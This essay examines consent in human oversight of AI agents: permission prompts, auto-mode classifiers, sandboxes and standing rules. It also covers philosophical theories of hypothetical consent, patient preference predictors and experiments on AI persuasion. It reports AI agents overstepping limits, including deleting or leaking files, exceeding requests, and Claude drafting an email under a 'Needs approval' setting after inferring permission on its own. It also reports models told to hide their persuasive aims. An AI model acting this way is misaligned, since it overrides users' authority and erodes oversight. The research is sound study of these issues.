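The 97 percent figure doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt closely will also approve 97. A person might also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which is a less likely reason to reject one small command. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires showing them something they ought to refuse.

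Anthropic tested this by showing 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command at some point in their sessions. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and the testers caught just six that it missed.

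Anthropic ran this study to support changing its own product's default. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes, but they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may not reflect fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the figures therefore compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, refusal rates were so low throughout that most users probably don't read these prompts properly.

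Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

An independent experiment produced more favorable evidence for human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance. Compared with the group that set rules, the group that decided on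 each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the overreach, and the group with automated review blocked about 14 points more.

So people who approved each action did at least as well as automated review, the opposite of what Anthropic found. The number of prompts might explain the difference. Nobody in Yan's experiment answered more than 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, whereas Claude Code users may see hundreds of prompts in a row that should be approved. People seem able to supervise an agent one action at a time for a short while, when problems are frequent enough to keep them alert.

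### Why people stop looking

Reading a permission prompt often doesn't help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or having flaws that would let this happen. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users were letting actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell them what they needed to know. Public reports probably overrepresent disasters, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail, but they help explain why.

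Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt typically shows the command an agent wants to run, not what the command will do to the user's files. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script approves everything in the script, which they may never have seen. Similarly, a patient who agrees to "procedure 4471" without knowing that it removes a kidney has hardly consented to losing the kidney.

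Reading prompts also takes up the time an agent is supposed to save. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's results suggest that people overstate how careful they are.

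Seventy-seven percent of them said they still look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, as long as the prompt makes clear which requests are risky.

Telling users to be more careful probably won't solve the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, which was not significantly different from the 67 percent among everyone else. Developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70 percent versus 43 percent).

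The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. This gives little reason to think that more warnings would help, though it doesn't show that learning about accidents makes people careless. Developers who looked at *diffs*, which list exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without scrutiny. People may pay more attention when they can see an effect instead of a command.

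### What has the user agreed to?

Suppose Nadia asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. Her downloads folder contains the only copy of her sister's wedding video, under a meaningless file name, and the agent wants to delete it. Designers have several ways to reduce the number of questions she has to answer, and under each of them she agrees to something different:

| Approach | What Nadia agrees to | Has she agreed to lose the video? |
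|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | Deleting a file with that name, in the 73rd prompt of the day | She has assented, probably without reading it |
| Fewer, weightier questions | Deleting files that have no backup | Yes, if the question makes this clear |
| Approval of a plan | Emptying her downloads folder | Yes, but only as part of the folder |
| A standing rule | Deleting old downloads without asking, a rule she set months ago | Only in a very general way |
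| A sandbox | Changes to a separate copy of her files | No, and she still has the video |
| Automated review | Letting a second model judge what the agent does | No, only to rely on the model's judgment |

Asking Nadia fewer, more important questions gives her the best chance of making a real decision about the video. Many developers seem to want this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. But someone has to decide which questions are important. If the agent doesn't notice that the video has no backup, it won't ask Nadia about it. Her original request is her only consent to anything the agent does without asking.

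Approving a plan works more like consenting to surgery. A patient who agrees to an operation has agreed to the stitches without approving each one. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do think about them. But a plan covers only what it describes, and one interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study approved an action, only to find that the agent did something different from what they expected. Unless someone compares the agent's actions with the plan, Nadia's approval shows what she permitted but very little about what the agent did.

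Standing rules could help by letting people decide once, while they are fresh, but Yan's participants mostly chose to keep being asked. They set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things an agent might do: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, or read private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask". The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower. The agent carried out 148 actions in this group that went beyond the user's request. A person had approved 133 of them when asked, and only 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

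People understandably choose "ask". Nadia doesn't know in January which files she will want to keep in June. But "ask" postpones the decision to a time when she may be tired. "Allow" avoids this, but her consent is then old and general, rather like that of blood donors whose samples a researcher wants to reuse ten years later.

Old permissions matter less if people can easily take them back. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. The five commercial agents they tested from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 were generally better, but one, Claude Cowork, gave users no way to withdraw its access to a folder within an old session. As far as the researchers could tell, a user would have to change the computer's settings, if that was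 possible, or uninstall the app.

A *sandbox* is an isolated space where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. Nadia might let the agent do whatever it likes to a copy of her files. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that similarly holds back every change until the user has seen a list of the effects and decided whether to keep them. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone the way deleting a file can. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

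This lets Nadia decide after the action, when she can see what happened, instead of before it. She then consents to the video itself instead of a command whose effects she has to guess. It doesn't remove fatigue, though, since a list of 4,000 deleted files is as easy to approve without reading as a prompt. It also can't help with an email the agent has already sent.

### When a model decides what the user meant

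Nadia has the least to do under automated review. Anthropic's classifier has to consider both what the user has authorized and how dangerous an action is to judge whether it is acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Like the surgeon in the ear case, it extended a real agreement to something the agreement didn't cover. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

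Users may not know that a model is making these decisions. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely see into or control. In one test they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An email draft is harmless, but a user who picks "Needs approval" has clearly told the model to ask first and, if anything, refused to let it decide. Even correctly inferring what someone would allow is different from getting their permission.

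### Is delegated approval still consent?

There is a good case that choosing automated review can itself be meaningful consent. People often delegate decisions, as patients do when they waive the details and leave the choice to their doctor. If Nadia knows that she stops reading after the first few prompts and turns on automated review for that reason, she is making a reasonable judgment about her own limits. That one decision probably reflects what she wants better than 73 clicks made while tired would. She can also consent to the reviewer's mistakes without knowing what they will be, just as patients accept the risks of surgery without knowing which complication they will get, if any.

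Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people can't be removed from these decisions. A reviewing model has to infer what the user wants from a request that is usually vague, and some of the information it needs is only in the user's head. However intelligent the model is, it can't know that a file with a meaningless name is precious to Nadia if nothing on her laptop indicates it. They also point out that in April 2026, none of the 21 commercial agents they studied relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That part of their argument is out of date, since Anthropic made auto mode the default four months later. The point about missing information still holds, but it supports asking Nadia only if she will read the question.

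A second objection is that preventing harm and respecting consent are different aims. A reviewer could block every dangerous action and still allow things the user would have refused. Auto mode mainly targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed at something outside the user's own environment. Suppose Nadia's agent reads her diary while looking for large files, but changes nothing and tells nobody. A reviewer concerned with damage might allow this, and she might still be furious. Anthropic's classifier does consider what the user has authorized, so it can take this kind of wrong into account, but almost all the results Anthropic reports are about dangerous actions.

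Auto mode also became the default in a way that looks a lot like notice-and-choice. Claude Code users who had never chosen a permission setting received a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Those who had already chosen a different default might get a one-time question about switching. Anyone who dismissed the notice without reading it, as people often do, has not decided to let a model approve things on their behalf. Switching back is quick, but that doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the change.

 

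Someone who turned auto mode on, knows roughly what it covers and can turn it off again has consented to the reviewer's judgment and accepted the risk that an honest mistake could lose something like a wedding video. Someone who never noticed the change is protected, perhaps very well, but has not authorized anything or accepted that risk.

Solove's proposal for data would suit the second user well. The company would owe them loyalty and reasonable care regardless of what they had clicked, and could not treat an unread notice as permission to risk their files. A regulator could let companies keep automated review as the default, since it seems to stop far more dangerous commands than tired people do, but forbid them from citing that default as proof that the user approved.

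## Can consent that was never given justify anything?

Someone who never noticed that an AI agent had switched to automated review might well have agreed to the switch if asked. People often defend what they do to others by claiming a kind of consent: "you didn't object", "you would have said yes" or "you'll thank me later". Only the first could describe someone who actually consented.

- *Tacit consent* is actual consent that a person gives by staying silent or doing nothing. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a patient who doesn't protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe.
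- *Presumed consent* treats a person as consenting, without a yes, until there is evidence of refusal. Under an opt-out law, a hospital may take organs from a dead adult who never registered an objection.
- *Hypothetical consent* is consent a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. An unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake.
- *After-the-fact consent* is approval that comes once the act is over. A man whose friends dragged him to a rehab clinic thanks them a year later.

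Predicted consent is an estimate of hypothetical consent. Idealized consent is hypothetical consent under better conditions, such as when the person knows more or thinks more clearly.

### "No contract at all"

The best-known attack on hypothetical consent in political philosophy is Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls. Rawls had argued that certain principles of justice are fair because self-interested people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin (1973) accepted for the sake of argument that they would, but asked why this should matter to people who never made the agreement. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is not a weak contract but "no contract at all".

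Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other is about to win and refuses, though before the game they would certainly have accepted a rule that hands played with a short deck are thrown in. Dworkin thinks the whole argument for the rule is that it is fair and sensible, and that pointing out that the other player would have agreed to it adds nothing.

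Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good argument. The owner of a painting might have sold it for $100 on Monday because they didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday they learn that it is valuable. Nobody is entitled to make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin allowed one kind of exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin thinks the man lost nothing by not being consulted, because his will favored the transfusion at the time.

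### What hypothetical consent can do

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, tries to explain why the exception exists and how far it goes. The first difficulty is that consenting is the use of a power, and an unused power has no effect. Water that would have been here in other circumstances doesn't help someone who is thirsty. The second difficulty is an argument that hypothetical consent is redundant:

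1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she wants to go on living.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living.
4. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch accepts the first three steps, at least for many cases, but not the last. A substance is soluble in water because of its physical structure, but several structures can make it soluble. Saying that the substance is soluble may be a more informative explanation of what it does in a living cell than describing its structure. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in all of these cases, and only when she would have agreed, then what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

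This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To find out when it does, Enoch asks why actual consent matters, and finds two reasons. One is *nonalienation*, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and the other is *sovereignty*, which is having the final say. To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch describes a father whose daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. An unsalted dinner doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but the decision about salt is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but it can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty, because the person hasn't actually made the decision.

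Suppose three unconscious patients need blood. The first would agree if awake. The second would refuse because of a fear of needles that he would love to be rid of. The third, a Christian Scientist, would refuse because of religious commitments that are central to who she is. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first two, but that treating the third is at least more troubling because it would be an assault on her self.

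Hypothetical consent justifies much less when the patient is conscious and nobody asks her. Suppose a nurse knows that a woman in a clinic's waiting room wants a flu shot, and injects her from behind without asking. The shot fits her values perfectly, but the nurse has made a decision that was hers to make. Enoch mentions a milder case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking.

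The example of the borrowed book shows that Dworkin's explanation of the bleeding man is incomplete. The loan also fit the colleague's will at the time, but the colleague still lost something by not being consulted, whereas the bleeding man lost nothing because he could not be consulted.

Enoch's view of the needle-phobic patient is harder to accept. If the patient refuses a transfusion while conscious and then passes out, Enoch says that passing out solves the main problem with giving it to him. But then a doctor who meets a refusal could wait for the patient to faint. Georgette Malette was unconscious when she arrived at the hospital in Ontario, and the court still enforced the refusal on her card. Unconsciousness also can't excuse a surgeon who removes a benign growth found during another operation, because the patient will be awake in a few hours and the growth can wait.

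### Emergencies and organ donation

Medicine's emergency rule lets doctors treat a patient who can't consent when treatment can't wait and nobody can establish the patient's wishes in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that calling this "presumed consent" could mean either that the patient has presumably consented already or that the patient would presumably consent if able to decide. The first is usually false, since people don't agree to surgery just by not carrying a card that forbids it. The second is often a reasonable presumption, because most people would consent and nothing suggests that this patient is different. On that reading, the emergency rule relies on hypothetical consent, supported by a guess about what most people want.

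Opt-out organ donation relies on the same guess, but someone could have asked the person at any time during their life. Defenders such as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler reply that if opting out is easy, the person stays in control. This would be a good argument if everyone knew about the rule and understood that silence meant yes. Silence might then even be tacit consent. The argument is weaker for someone who has never heard of the register.

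In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82 percent stayed donors, and when people had to choose with no default, 79 percent said yes. The last figure suggests that presuming consent would be right for most of these people but wrong for roughly one in five, some of whom would opt out.

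Defaults have a less obvious effect on actual donations. Adam Arshad, Benjamin Anderson and Adnan Sharif (2019) compared 17 opt-out countries with 18 opt-in countries. The opt-out countries had 20.3 deceased donors per million people and the opt-in countries had 15.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The opt-out countries also had far fewer living donors. Comparisons between countries can't isolate the law's effect, because countries also differ in their hospitals, road deaths and much else.

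Changes within a country don't settle the matter either. Families' agreement to donation rose in the few years after Wales adopted an opt-out law in 2015. England followed in 2020, but the UK's rate of agreement then fell from nearly 70 percent to about 60 percent. The pandemic began that same year, so the law may not have caused the fall.

In many opt-out countries, doctors still ask the family about donation and rarely go ahead if relatives object. Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979 and has one of the world's highest donation rates, but its transplant officials mostly credit trained hospital coordinators who find potential donors and talk to relatives. Families apparently find a registered decision much more persuasive than presumed consent. In the UK, about nine in ten families support donation when the dead person had registered a decision to donate, compared with around half when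 the law presumes the person agreed.

Opt-out laws may have a simpler defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the benefit to the recipient is huge and the harm to the dead person much smaller, which could justify the policy without any claim that the person consented. But this argument implies that the state might have to override a registered refusal if the need for organs were great enough, which few supporters of these laws would accept.

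### Predicting what a patient would say

When an incapacitated patient has left no instructions, relatives usually have to decide what the patient would have chosen, and they often get it wrong. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's choice from what demographically similar people say they want. Critics objected that this method reveals little about the individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed the P4, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing.

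*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet finished and formally tested a full P4. Simpler systems have been tested. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6 percent of the time and were more accurate than the respondents' own partners. Two of the P4's critics, Starke and Jox, helped build them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, a language model now long out of date, predicted treatment choices with about 70 percent accuracy after seeing some of each person's other answers.

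A predictor that is right 70 percent of the time may do as well as a typical relative, but it is wrong about three patients in ten. Earp and colleagues hope for higher accuracy, citing a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews. The models matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The models' actual accuracy is lower than 85 percent because people don't always repeat their own answers. If they do so 80 percent of the time, a model that does 85 percent as well is right 68 percent of the time.

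*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. Seeing 20 examples of a person's choices hardly improved language models' predictions of how that person would allocate kidneys. Simple statistical models trained on the same examples did much better, and one reached 82 percent. The examples evidently contained the information, so the problem was how the language models used it. Newer models or better training may fix this.

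Such a system is difficult to test on the patients it is meant for. Patients who die can't confirm the prediction, and although those who recover can give an opinion, Earp and colleagues point out that the illness may have changed what they want. Researchers therefore mostly test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined cases, but people who have never been seriously ill may be poor judges of what they would want.

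*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personal data don't solve the problem. If a patient once wrote to a friend about life support, the family should read that message, with its date and context, instead of a model's imitation of the patient. If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word.

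The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since a model might combine hundreds of faint hints that no relative would notice. But the family would then find it hard to check the model's reasoning, and a wrong answer in a familiar voice could be very persuasive. Quoting the patient seems better whenever there is something to quote.

### A correct prediction is not a yes

Suppose someone solves these problems and builds a predictor that is never wrong. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that satisfying a patient's preferences is not the same as respecting their autonomy, and doubts that anyone can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer make decisions. Annoni thinks predictors could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as honoring the patient's identity and relieving some of the burden on relatives. Earp and colleagues follow the more common view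 that treating patients according to the values they held when they could last decide respects their former autonomy.

Enoch's distinction explains what is right in both views. A perfect predictor could help doctors avoid treating an unconscious patient in a way that violates her deepest commitments, but it could not give her the final say. Consent is a power that only she, or someone she has authorized, can use, and a prediction only describes how she would have used it. Even an infallible prediction would not give a doctor permission to treat a patient who is awake, just as knowing what the woman wanted did not give the nurse in the waiting room permission.

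Earp and colleagues pass on a suggestion that would turn a prediction into something much closer to consent. While a person can still decide, the model would draft an advance directive, a document that records how they want doctors to treat them if they lose capacity. The person would then correct and sign it. Signing is the person's own decision, even if the model's draft was full of errors.

People seem to make corrections when they get the chance. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five rounds of scenarios to train an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them, and nine revised at least one stated preference during the process. Some did this to steer the agent's reasoning, not because they had changed their minds. Either way, a system that used only their first answers would have missed something they wanted to say.

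### What people would want if they knew better

A predictor's designers also have to decide what it should predict. If a patient would refuse an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, Earp and colleagues want the system to recommend the injection anyway, because it fits the patient's deeper values. This is idealized consent, and its appeal is clearest when people lack one simple fact. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak the language. Most people would hold him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river.

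Even here, the man's hypothetical consent justifies stopping him only until somebody can ask him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), a *soft paternalist* would restrain him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him.

Asking what people would accept if they were rational is more dangerous, because a government could tell a citizen who refuses its authority that a rational person would consent. Enoch thinks the redundancy argument is much stronger here, because asking what a rational person would agree to may already be asking what there is good reason to do. In that case, the citizen's consent really is redundant. The government also can't satisfy a demand for sovereignty this way, since it could follow everyone's deepest commitments and still be a dictatorship.

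The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of idealization in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for a very powerful AI. Suppose a man chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree, and it should take less agreement to stop it from acting than to make it act.

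In the boxes example, the correction is obvious. Suppose the AI instead extrapolates the wishes of Enoch's Christian Scientist. If it corrects only her medical beliefs, she may still refuse the transfusion, since she never doubted it would save her life. If it corrects every false belief, and its designers are sure her religion is false, she accepts. If it makes her more the person she wishes she were, she may become more devout and refuse more firmly. The woman is the same in all three cases, so her answer depends on who chose the procedure.

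Yudkowsky saw the difficulty and proposed that the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish it to. This is an improvement, because it lets people's own standards correct the designers' choices. But the AI needs some procedure to work out how people would want it to extrapolate, and the designers have to supply the first one and decide whose wishes to include. Their choice of procedure would hardly matter if every starting procedure led to the same result, but the Christian Scientist's case gives no reason to expect that.

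A useful test from Enoch is that idealizing a person's response is legitimate only if the reason for doing so fits the reason we cared about their actual response. If we want an AI to serve people's values, it makes sense to correct their factual mistakes. But when we ask for consent because the decision belongs to them, replacing their answer with a better-informed one takes that decision away from them. Yudkowsky's proposal described a goal for an AI, not a theory of permission, and it is more plausible as a goal.

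### Thanking the person who interfered

Approval after the fact has one advantage over all these estimates in that a real person gives it. Gerald Dworkin discussed it in his 1972 article "Paternalism". He described parents who impose restrictions that their children resist as wagering that the children will later see the wisdom of those restrictions. He called this later approval "future-oriented consent". For adults, Dworkin put more weight on what rational people would agree to in advance. For example, knowing that we are prone to depression, we might all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide.

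Later approval can be good evidence that an intervention served someone's interests or values, but it is much less plausible that the approval makes the intervention permissible. Suppose two men have friends who force them into the same clinic for the same reasons. One thanks his friends a year later, and the other dies in a car crash before he has made up his mind. It would be strange if the crash meant that the second man's friends had wronged him. In Ronald Dworkin's reverse case, the convert later condemned the transfusion, but the doctor had acted rightly in giving it.

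Approval also doesn't explain why treating some patients is more troubling than treating others. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids her to accept blood, but who sees nothing bad in having received it. She could wake up perfectly happy with the result, yet giving her the transfusion would still be more troubling than giving one to the man who is afraid of needles.

A deeper problem arises if the intervention itself produces the approval. Suppose the clinic gives its patients a drug that makes them grateful for whatever has just happened. They all approve of the treatment, but they would also approve if it had harmed them. Before the clinic could use their gratitude to justify the treatment, it would have to show that the drug improved their judgment. It couldn't rely on the patients' belief that it did, because that belief depends on the judgment in question.

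In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave an example of the same difficulty in which nobody loses their reason. Two people hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and some psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their will. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. If later endorsement were enough to justify a conversion, it would justify converting both people and then converting them back.

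An endorsement can still have worth when an intervention helped cause it. Education and recovery from addiction both change how people judge. A man who leaves the clinic sober may be grateful because he can keep a job and see his daughter, which he already wanted when he was drinking. His gratitude rests partly on standards the clinic didn't give him. It would mean less if the clinic had also taught him not to care about his daughter. The distinction isn't always sharp, since a long enough treatment could change nearly everything a person cares about, and an AI system rewarded for later approval might have an incentive to do that.

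People can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance. Gerald Dworkin recalls how Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged to be released when he heard the Sirens. That order justified keeping him tied up, whether or not he thanked the crew afterward.

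## How well can AI systems get people to agree?

Researchers have recently begun to measure how far an ordinary conversation with an AI system can change what people agree to. In the largest experiments, a few minutes of chat got noticeably more people to sign petitions and give money, and AI systems were more persuasive in writing than skilled human persuaders. Most of the acts were small commitments, though, and many people still refused.

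### What simple asking achieves

People agree to more than we might expect when someone merely asks. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, invited 203 undergraduates to a psychology lab. An experimenter asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take them out of the room "to check for some things". One hundred agreed, 56 of them without hesitation. The other 100 students only imagined the request. Of these, 28 percent thought they would hand over their phone, and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would.

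In a second experiment, with 200 students, the experimenter told half that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their pay. Among those who faced the real request, 83 percent complied after this reminder and 90 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the students who got the reminder understood it. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply because refusing someone to their face is awkward, and that telling them their rights doesn't make it less awkward.

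Students may trust an experimenter more than they would trust a stranger, but the pattern also appears outside the lab. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search them or their cars, and 16,225 agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a bonus for guessing how many drivers had agreed, and the average guess was about 65 percent.

A polite person with a little authority can already get nearly everyone to agree to something intrusive, so an AI system that did the same would not be doing anything new. The experiments also show that we shouldn't rely on our own sense of what we would refuse, which is a good reason to measure what AI systems can do instead of guessing.

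### Signatures and donations

Most early research on AI persuasion measured opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted with AI models. In most of the chats, the model tried to get the person to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models to hide this aim. Afterward, anyone willing to sign could enter their name and email address on a separate website. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

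The persuasive chats, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and those who had talked to a persuading model gave about 8 pence more of it to the petition's sponsor.

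The second experiment compared eight strategies. Earlier work had found that having the model supply facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions. In this experiment, that strategy was again among the best at changing opinions, but it was the worst at getting signatures, raising the rate by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. These differences are modest, and even supplying facts worked fairly well.

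More generally, the versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the comparison is between versions, and there were only 15 in the first experiment and eight in the second. With so few, a moderate correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures could have been missed. But two other results support the finding. Facts did poorly, and opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

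That last result makes the effect look less sinister. Someone who already opposes facial recognition and signs a petition against it after a nudge may be doing what they already meant to do. But the result also shows that an AI can get someone to say yes without changing their mind. If facts had produced most of the signatures, we could suppose that people were responding to reasons, but the pressure of a pledge worked at least as well as facts did.

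### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people skilled at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again.

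AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for human debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 8.2 |
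| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same 43, against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterward but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

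The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. This suggests that limiting how much and how fast a persuading chatbot may write could be a simple safeguard. But the researchers tested the limit only on opinions. Facts were the weakest way to get signatures in the petition experiments, so a slower AI might lose much less of its ability to get people to act.

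The fourth experiment did measure action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's advantage came more from larger gifts than from more people giving. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

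The canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking, but here they had to type every message because the researchers had disabled pasting. A fundraiser at someone's front door also benefits from the awkwardness that got students to hand over their phones. The result shows that AI is better than these professionals at fundraising by text, a large and growing medium, but not that it would beat them in person.

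In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fundraising experiment got a new £1 bonus, their earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

The fading of persuasion is more reassuring for elections, which are often months away, than for consent, because an agreement can outlast the persuasion that produced it. A patient whom a chatbot talks into an operation may have lost all enthusiasm for it a few months later, when it is too late to withdraw.

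### More claims, less accuracy

The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that the volume of information matters. Its *How do AI models persuade?* summarizes experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, in which 19 AI models tried to change the political opinions of more than 76,000 people. Telling a model to emphasize facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to persuade. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one percentage point.

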